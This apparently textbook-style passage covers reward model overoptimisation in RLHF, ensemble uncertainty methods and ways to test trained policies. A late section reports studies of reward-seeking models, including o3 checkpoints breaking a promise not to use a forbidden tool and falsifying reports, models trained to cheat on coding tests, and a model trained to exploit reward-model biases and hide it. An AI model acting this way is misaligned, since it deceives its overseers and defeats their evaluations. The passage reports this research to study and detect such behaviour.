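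In the Atari games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not heavily outnumber new ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether discarding old answers helps with language models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy on it with PPO.

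Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far worked better than fitting it to the newest round alone or to a fixed-size sample from all rounds, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. All three options clearly beat a single round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while the gold reward of the fourth-round policies stayed above zero.

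With the newest-round option, the last reward model was trained on no more comparisons than the first, so it improved because the responses being compared were more relevant. However, the test didn't hold the total number of labels equal, since four rounds need four times as many as one.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the policy from its original supervised version in every round was safest. When they continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimisation had made that policy's responses less varied, so further training had fewer different responses to learn from. Even with the best settings, the gains levelled off after about three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained. The reward models were tiny by current standards, with 70 million or 160 million parameters.

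### Choosing pairs by disagreement

If labels are scarce, it makes sense to ask about the pairs whose answers would improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked about those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

Suppose three models give the first clip in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred. For another pair, all three predict 50%. The average is 50% both times, but the variance is 0.107 for the first pair and zero for the second. Asking a person to compare the first pair would show which models are wrong. For the second pair, the models agree that the two clips are about equally good.

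In some of the 2017 tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers an explanation, based on experiments with Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE algorithm. Pairs with high disagreement often showed behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. For example, once a robot has learned to walk, comparing two ways of falling over helps it little, even if the reward models' predictions for them differ widely.

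A good question therefore has to have an uncertain answer that is relevant to the policy. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) propose a rule that directs questions at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified setting, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than T^((b+1)/(b+2)), where b is a positive parameter that balances reward against distribution shift. With b = 1, the bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many rounds.

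### Why online collection helps in theory

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares learning from a fixed dataset with learning from new comparisons in each round. Instead of using the Bradley-Terry model, its method directly learns the probability that one response beats another, which allows for preferences that form a cycle.

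For a fixed dataset, their guarantee depends on coverage, like the earlier guarantees for pessimism. They doubt that language models ever meet the coverage condition. They cite a training run in which the average ratio of a response's new probability to its original one exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two versions of Google's Gemma model, one of which could plausibly supply training data for the other.

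Their online method uses two policies in each round. The first is the best policy according to the comparisons so far. The second produces the responses whose comparison with the first policy's responses is most uncertain. People then compare the two policies' responses, and their answers are added to the dataset.

For each round, the proof uses the ratio of the model's largest possible error on the new pairs to its accumulated error on the old ones. For suitable classes of preference models, the sum of the squares of these ratios, each capped at 1, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. After enough rounds, the average capped square is therefore at most 1/2, so in at least one round the ratio is no more than about 0.71. Enough comparisons per round make the error on the old pairs small, so the error on the new pairs in that round is also small.

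The result replaces the coverage condition with a limit on how complicated preferences can be. It guarantees only that some round produces a good policy, so the developer still needs a validation set to identify that round. The number of comparisons per round grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall.

Finding the most uncertain policy is impractical for a neural network, so in their experiments Ye and colleagues drew four responses from the current policy and used the best one. Another language model supplied the preferences. After three rounds, the online policy won 78% of comparisons with the best policy trained on a fixed dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges responses against its own, the online policy's win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-dataset policy.

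These numbers don't isolate the benefit of fresh data, because the online method also used more comparisons per prompt. The fixed dataset had one per prompt, while the online method needed three to find the best of four responses in a knockout, and it repeated this over several rounds.

### Fixed and refreshed reward models at equal label cost

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways and compared the results after the same number of preference labels. A much larger reward model, fitted to real human feedback, supplied the labels by simulating human choices.

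| Method | Source of the compared responses | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy | One reward model, fitted after all the choices |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | Both models retrained from their starting points every 25,600 choices |
| Online | The current policy | Both models adjusted after every 64 choices |
| Online with chosen pairs | The current policy, using the pair with the most disagreement | Both models adjusted after every 64 choices |

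All three methods with updates did much better than the offline one. Comparing the offline and periodic methods best isolates the effect of updating, because the periodic method repeats the offline procedure with newer responses. The best method, online training with chosen pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's result with 200,000.

For each prompt, this method drew sixteen responses from the current policy and picked the pair on which 100 small reward models disagreed most. Every candidate was therefore relevant to the policy's current behavior, unlike many of the pairs in the PEBBLE experiments. On a question about a comment's sentiment, the models disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

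With continuous updating, performance collapsed after some number of batches. The training signal for a response was its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this signal. Saving an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate also helped, but gave worse results.

They also project that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. The offline data stop at about 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the curve by a factor of 5,000. The tenfold saving was measured, although the simulator that supplied the choices also judged the results. In both the 2017 test and this one, refreshed reward models did better with the same number of labels, but neither test used human answers for the comparison.

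### Three ways to combine an ensemble

If nobody can label the new behaviour, disagreement among several reward models fitted to the same task can give some warning that their scores are unreliable. The models should score a response similarly where the comparisons determine its reward, but elsewhere their different random starting weights can lead to different scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine these scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. The following example uses five reward models and λ = 0.5.

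| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.8, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.40 | 0.8 | 1.35 |
| C | −0.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 1.70 | −0.7 | 0.96 |

Each rule picks a different response. The mean picks C, although one model scores it far lower than the others do. The minimum picks A, because only each response's lowest score counts. The variance rule picks B, where the models' scores differ only a little.

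The models' scores need a common zero point before they are combined. Comparisons determine a model's scores for each prompt only up to an added constant, so one model could score every response far higher than the others do. That model would then almost never supply the minimum score. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

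### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula:

reward = −β × log( average of exp(−score/β) )

The formula can be derived by imagining an adversary who weights the models to minimize their weighted average score plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The formula gives the lowest total the adversary can reach. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β).

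This suggests a default for λ. If β is also the coefficient on the KL penalty in policy training, then λ = 1/(2β) and needs no separate tuning. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients don't have to be equal, so a developer can choose to be more or less cautious.

The variance rule can be very inaccurate when β is small. With β = 0.25, λ is 2 and response C gets a reward of 1.70 − 2 × 1.48 = −1.26, well below the lowest of its five scores. The full formula gives −0.30. The variance is also a rough estimate. For normally distributed scores, its relative error with K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five models and 100% with three. This may be another reason choosing pairs by the disagreement of three models worked poorly in 2017.

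During data collection, someone will check a response whose reward is uncertain, so it can be worth encouraging the policy to try it. For this reason, Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for uncertainty and reports better results than earlier methods with the same amount of data. If nobody will check a response, uncertainty is a reason to lower its score.

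### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to compare pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They made two versions of the data, one with correct labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between people. They fitted five reward models to the same data, each with a different random seed, then optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against them.

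With best-of-n sampling for n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were correct, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's minimum or the variance rule led to no overoptimisation, but using its mean led to some when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

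The disagreement between the models helps to explain why. With noisy labels, the variance between their rewards grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% when it was trained with the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated. Four or five models worked better than three, with little difference between four and five.

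### Why reward models share errors

*Helping or Herding?* reports less encouraging results from human preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

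All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses best out of 16 more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy was trained on one of them.

In best-of-n sampling on the summarisation task, the win rates over the original policy were as follows, with a larger reward model as judge.

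| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have overrated all three. A separate language model not trained on those data also preferred the ensembles, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation during reinforcement learning.

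Fine-tuned copies of one language model start with the same internal features. If one of those features is a misleading sign of quality, several copies are likely to rely on it and apply it to unfamiliar responses in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this in the responses that one reward model ranked highest. Reward models that shared its pretraining scored these responses much higher than models with different pretraining did.

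Pretraining the ensemble members differently reduced the problem but did not remove it. On a task of helping users, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post. Training on factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. In each case, the members favoured the same change, so the variance between their scores was no reason to lower the score.

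Coste and colleagues showed that ensembles help when reward models make different mistakes, but Eisenstein and colleagues showed that policies also exploit mistakes the models share. The feeding robot's signed distance is probably another example of a shared mistake, because any reward model fitted to those comparisons would tend to learn it.

### Newer uncertainty methods

Keeping one language model and varying only a small part of it, such as the final layers, takes less compute than an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these methods by how often they are confident and wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses don't overlap. The language model's size and starting point mattered most, and starting from a model already tuned to score responses would have helped much of the earlier work. These tests used existing preference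 data, so they don't show which method best protects a policy during training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calculates an uncertainty for each response and uses it in GRPO. It relies on conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to set how wide a range must be to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. The standard guarantee depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones, which becomes less true as the policy is trained.

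In control tasks, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement between annotators. It reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than nine other algorithms. This is its best result, not its average, and the nine include algorithms such as PPO that don't account for uncertainty.

### Labels, computing and lost gains

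In the 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25. Labels cost far more when the answers are long or on specialist subjects, because someone has to read and check those answers. Online training also needs raters to be available while it runs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the current policy writes one batch of responses before training resumes, and comparisons of those responses are added to the existing ones.

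An ensemble of five separate reward models requires training five models and scoring every response five times. Pretraining each model separately costs much more, and few developers could afford it for large models. The 100 small reward models in the Asghari experiment added less than 5% to the parameters because they shared everything except their final layers, but they probably shared many errors too. Shared errors are less serious when disagreement between the models is used only to choose which questions to ask, since new comparisons can still correct the reward model.

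Choosing by the minimum can also select a worse response. If response C in the earlier example is really worth 2.3 and its lowest score is a mistake, choosing A by the minimum gives up 1.3. If the lowest score is right, choosing C by the mean loses 1.7 compared with A. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall and that the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

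*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) goes further and gives guarantees for a method that uses the best-fitting reward with no deduction for uncertainty. A KL penalty helps explain how this can work. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the best policy under the penalty makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the original policy. When β is 1, this limit is about 2.7, so data from the original policy still represent the new one well. When β is 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, and there is a much stronger case for deducting for uncertainty.

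### Choosing between new labels and caution

When labels take little effort to collect, as with clips that people can judge in a few seconds, the evidence supports updating the reward model frequently. Developers should draw pairs from the current policy, keep the old comparisons, and use disagreement among reward models to choose which candidate pairs to label. They have less need to lower uncertain scores, because the next batch of labels can correct them.

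When labels are expensive, saving part of the labelling budget for later batches is better than spending it all before training. One or two later batches capture much of the benefit, since gains in Wolf's experiments levelled off after about three rounds. Penalizing variance in the predicted reward can protect the policy between batches. Some pairs should still be chosen at random, because choosing only pairs on which the reward models disagree will miss any error they all share.

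When new labels are impossible to get, the best option is an ensemble with the variance rule and a small KL penalty, using models with different pretraining if they exist. The policy should also stay closer to its starting point than it would with fresh comparisons. Rising disagreement among the reward models is a good reason to stop training, though low disagreement doesn't justify continuing.

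## Testing whether the trained policy matches human preferences

Training raises the learned reward whether or not the policy gets better, so developers need other evidence that people prefer what the policy now does. The easiest tests check the reward model against stored comparisons. These can rule out a bad reward model early, but they don't cover the behaviour that training produced. With more effort, developers can score the new policy's outputs, train a second policy from scratch, or ask people to compare the new policy with the old one.

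### Held-out accuracy and benchmarks

Low accuracy on held-out comparisons is a good reason not to train on a reward model, but high accuracy is weak evidence that the trained policy will match human preferences. Tien and colleagues' robots failed even when trained on reward models that were over 90% accurate.

A benchmark replaces the developer's own held-out set with a public one, so that different reward models can be compared. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% were unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so existing models are unlikely to have trained on them. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth has questions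 with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

The best reward model averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

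To see whether the benchmark predicts anything useful, the researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

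| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones that match the policy | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two fitted on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from a different language model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models but didn't help choose among the nine decent ones. Of those nine, the lowest-scoring model led to a PPO result of 60.2 and the highest-scoring to 59.8. The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, yet PPO barely improved the policy when trained with them.

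Malik and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of mismatch. A reward model does worse in PPO if it was built from a different language model than the policy, or if its comparisons used different prompts from PPO training. The first mismatch had the larger effect, even though the two language models shared a base model and differed only in their later training. Best-of-n sampling doesn't reveal the problem because it only selects among responses generated by the original policy.

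The experiment doesn't establish how the mismatch hurts performance, though low reward variance on the policy's responses may be the reason. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, and four other sets of benchmark scores showed the same pattern. The researchers advise developers to reuse the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to fit a new one to their own policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

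### Testing on someone else's comparisons

A reward model can also be tested on comparisons that other people collected for the same broad purpose. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They fitted reward models to one dataset and tested them on the others in the same category, without adapting them to any examples from those datasets.

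They mainly studied "weak-to-strong" training, in which a small reward model labels the data for a larger one. But they also fitted the larger model directly to the original labels, which isolates the effect of changing the dataset. The table shows the accuracy of these directly fitted models, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Anthropic data come from the AI developer of that name.

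| Fitted to | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The HelpSteer3 model's accuracy drops 18.4 points when tested on the Anthropic data. Of that drop, 6.7 points are due to the Anthropic comparisons being harder to predict, since even a model fitted to them gets only 72.6%. The remaining 11.7 points come from training on a different dataset.

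Calculated this way, the average drop across both categories and two families of language models was 5.2 points. It was about 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness, where some reward models did better on a new dataset than the model fitted to it. Using labels from a small reward model added another 1.15 points to the drop with the simplest method. Penalizing changes to the large model's internal representations reduced that addition to 0.23 points, but most of the total drop remained because it came from the change of dataset.

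The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the UltraFeedback preferences come from GPT-4 instead of people. A reward model may therefore lose accuracy because it generalises badly or because the new raters have different preferences. In the second case, it could still be right for the original raters. Le and colleagues don't separate these explanations, and they didn't train any policies on the reward models.

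### Scoring the policy's own outputs

The next step is to test the reward model on responses from the policy that trained on it. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret here because better responses are harder to tell apart. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested one reward model on three sets of increasingly good responses. It was 74% accurate on responses from their early models, 70% on responses picked by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

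Calibration shows whether such a drop in accuracy is a problem. A reward model is well calibrated if its score differences predict how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. If the scores imply that the model will be right on 67% of the new pairs, and it is, then the responses are closer in quality and the scores reflect that. If the scores imply 80% but the model is right on only 67%, it is overconfident about the new policy's responses.

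Calibration should be checked separately at each score level, because a reward model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident at the highest scores, where the trained policy's responses are. Bai and colleagues fitted reward models to helpfulness data. The models were very well calibrated on responses like those in the training data, but they were less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores, partly because the data contained few high-scoring responses.

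Developers can get another warning, without collecting new labels, by checking where the policy's scores fall in the range of scores on the original comparisons. Early in the project, the policies' helpfulness scores were well inside that range, but their scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers were at the very top, where there was little data. These policies had learned to give the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. People had marked the more harmful response in each pair, so the comparisons contained little information about what an excellent answer looks like.

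#### A second reward model

Bai and colleagues also tested for overoptimisation by splitting their comparisons into two halves and fitting a separate reward model to each. They trained policies on one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but the second model's scores were lower than the first's later on, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. The gap was smaller for larger reward models.

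Scoring the policy with a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, works like using a held-out test set. But both halves contain the same kinds of responses, judged by the same pool of people, so the two reward models can share errors, as members of an ensemble can. A gap between their scores is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but similar scores are only weak evidence that the policy is sound. The test also leaves each reward model with only half the data.

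### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

When people keep comparing new clips during training, the reward model and the policy change together. The policy may end up behaving well because a series of reward models each corrected its latest mistakes, even if the final reward model could not be used to train a new agent to do the task. The retraining test checks for this by freezing the final reward model and training a new agent on it from random weights. Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on Atari games in 2018, in a short part of a longer paper.

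McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied retraining in more detail with HalfCheetah. A program generated 2,000 comparisons from the known true reward, with some Bradley-Terry noise. The researchers varied only the original agent's total training steps, from 1 million to 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retrained agents per setting.

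With more training, the original agents earned a higher true reward, but the retrained agents earned a lower one. A developer who looked only at the original agents would have concluded that the longest training produced the best reward function.

The likely reason is that the reward model in the long runs had seen few comparisons that would help it tell bad movement from slightly better movement, and a new agent starts by flailing. The comparisons were collected in 50 rounds, so the agent took about 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. In the long runs, most of the compared clips showed an agent that was already running well. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it by adding clips of poor behaviour to the data.

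Another experiment used a small grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely left it, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and a single neural network sometimes gave squares there a very high reward. Some retrained agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every retrained agent did at least as well as its original. The five networks overrated different squares, so averaging reduced these errors. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those would have missed its benefit.

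These results come from very simple tasks. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. In a separate grid task, training the original agents for longer did not harm the retrained ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent in a small grid either finds the best policy or fails to explore at all, which would make a gradual decline unlikely.

For a language model, the equivalent test is to start again from the supervised model and train it on the final reward model alone. Failure matters most to a developer who plans to reuse the reward, for example with a stronger algorithm or a newer language model. A developer who needs only the finished policy can test it directly, and it may still be good. Success shows that a policy can learn the task from the beginning with that reward in that environment, but a different environment or more optimisation could still expose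 errors in the reward.

### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, it can be compared with the learned one without training any agent. Simply subtracting one from the other would count harmless differences as errors, such as a change of scale or potential-based shaping. EPIC, a distance introduced by Gleave and colleagues in 2021, removes these first. It replaces the reward r for moving from state s to s′ by action a with

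r(s, a, s′) + average of [ γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′) ]

where A, S and S′ are random actions and states, with S and S′ drawn from the same distribution. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the terms in the average subtract it again. The distance between two rewards adjusted in this way depends on their correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

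It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The distance depends heavily on which transitions are chosen. The feeding robot's learned reward, for example, wrongly kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head. If every transition ends with the spoon in front of the face, the correlation between the two rewards is 1 and the distance is 0. If the final positions are spread evenly from 30 cm in front of the mouth to 30 cm behind it, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71.

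An average can also hide a few serious errors. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is correct except on a random 0.1% of transitions, which it overrates by 5. The distance is only about 0.08, but an agent that learns to repeat those transitions can earn a very high learned reward.

Conversely, a learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward can rise while the learned reward is still good enough to train on. In the grid task where longer training did not harm retrained agents, this distance began to rise after 400,000 steps. EPIC is therefore most useful for finding where two rewards disagree, and only in experiments where the true reward is known.

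### Asking people to compare the policies

The most direct test is to show people the behavior of the trained policy and an alternative, such as the reference policy or the version already in use, and ask which they prefer. Raters shouldn't know which is which, the order should be random, and the prompts should be new. It also helps to use raters whose choices weren't used to train the reward model.

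Suppose people prefer the new policy in 224 of 400 comparisons, or 56%. The standard error is

√( 0.56 × 0.44 / 400 ) = 0.025

so the 95% confidence interval is 56% ± 4.9 points, or roughly 51% to 61%. The new policy is probably better on these prompts, but the improvement could be tiny.

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. If four people each judged the same 100 pairs, their answers will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same pair, the 400 answers carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 211, independent ones. The interval widens to about 49% to 63%, which includes 50%, or no improvement. Collecting one judgment on each of 400 different prompts would have been a better use of the raters' time.

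The win rate also tests the reward model. A win rate of 56% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model scores the new policy's responses 2 points higher than the old policy's, it predicts a win rate of 88%, so a measured win rate of 56% means that most of the apparent gain is not real. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers thought the policies improved a lot during training, but not by as much as the reward models predicted.

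They also used crowdworkers to check whether newer comparisons make a better reward model. They trained one policy on a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of early models' responses. They trained a second on a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, but two-thirds of these involved better responses, from best-of-n sampling or from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports the earlier simulated results on refreshing a reward model, this time with people making the comparisons and judging the final policies.

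A new policy can win on average and still lose badly on one kind of prompt. The same 224 wins could consist of 210 out of 350 on ordinary questions (60%) and 14 out of 50 on medical ones (28%). With only 50 medical questions, the interval for that group is wide, about 16% to 40%, but all of it is below 50%, so the new policy is almost certainly worse there.

#### Rare failures

Win rates are a poor way to detect rare but serious failures, so these have to be counted separately. Suppose a robot completes 300 trials without hurting anyone. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. When no failures are seen, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

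At a failure rate of 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, including any unusual situations in which failures are more likely.

### What raters cannot see

A preference test can only measure what raters notice. If raters spot half of all failures and see none in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

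Bai and colleagues give an example of an error that is easy to miss. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the other gives a fluent explanation with mistakes, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward models strongly preferred the second response. The researchers had written it themselves, so it was unlike the responses in the training data. But a rater who doesn't know the numbers could easily make the same choice, and a comparison with human preferences would then count the reward model's choice as correct.

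Raters may also disagree about what counts as good. On about 320 test pairs, the largest reward model's preferences matched those of Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers' preferences did. A win rate therefore measures the preferences of a particular group under particular instructions.

Giving raters more information can reduce some of these problems. For example, they can check facts against sources, run the code instead of reading it, or watch a robot from several angles. Experts can also judge a smaller sample to estimate how often ordinary raters miss something. None of this helps with consequences that appear after the test, as when advice turns out badly a year later.

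### Policies that act on beliefs about the grader

People also can't see why a policy behaves well. A language model may be honest because training made it honest in general, or because it predicts that honesty will be rewarded in this situation. A model of either kind would do equally well in a human comparison.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to tell these cases apart. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

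The researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Stating this in a prompt doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. One copy of the model was trained on documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents need to include both preferences, because a model trained only on the grader's might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

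Next, both copies promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then faced a coding task that they could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also showed this pattern on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The late version was more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership.

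The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method was less reliable on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets.

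These numbers don't directly apply to rewards learned from human preferences. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and they chose coding partly because it offers clear cues about what is graded. They count a reward model as a grader, so a policy trained on human preferences could develop the same tendency. The study doesn't measure how often that happens.

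One language model was trained to exploit the biases of reward models used in RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it as an exercise in finding hidden objectives, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replication for other researchers to use. Because its objective was trained in deliberately, the model shows that a policy can behave this way, but not that ordinary preference training produces such policies.

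In practice, a policy may behave better in tests than in use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, warn that a good score may then not distinguish models with good aims from models that aim only for a good grade. Developers can reduce this risk by including tasks with no sign of grading and by reviewing samples of real use. They can also repeat the belief experiment on their own policy, although a null result may only mean that the invented documents failed to change the policy's beliefs.

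### Which claim each result supports

Each result applies only to the kinds of responses, raters and environments used in the test.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High held-out accuracy | The reward model predicts choices between responses like those people compared. |
| High benchmark score | The reward model is probably good at picking among existing responses. It may still be a poor choice for PPO. |
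| Good accuracy on another group's comparisons | What the reward model learned also fits that group's prompts and raters. |
| Good calibration on the policy's highest-scoring responses | Score differences between those responses predict what people prefer. |
| A second reward model's score keeps pace with the first | The policy isn't exploiting errors specific to the first reward model. It may be exploiting shared ones. |
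| A fresh agent succeeds on the frozen reward | The final reward model can teach the task from the beginning in that environment. |
| Small EPIC distance from the true reward | The two rewards agree on average over the chosen transitions. |
| 56% wins in 400 independent comparisons | Raters like these probably prefer the new policy on prompts like these, perhaps only slightly. |
| No failures in 300 realistic trials | Failures that raters can detect probably occur in less than about 1% of uses. |
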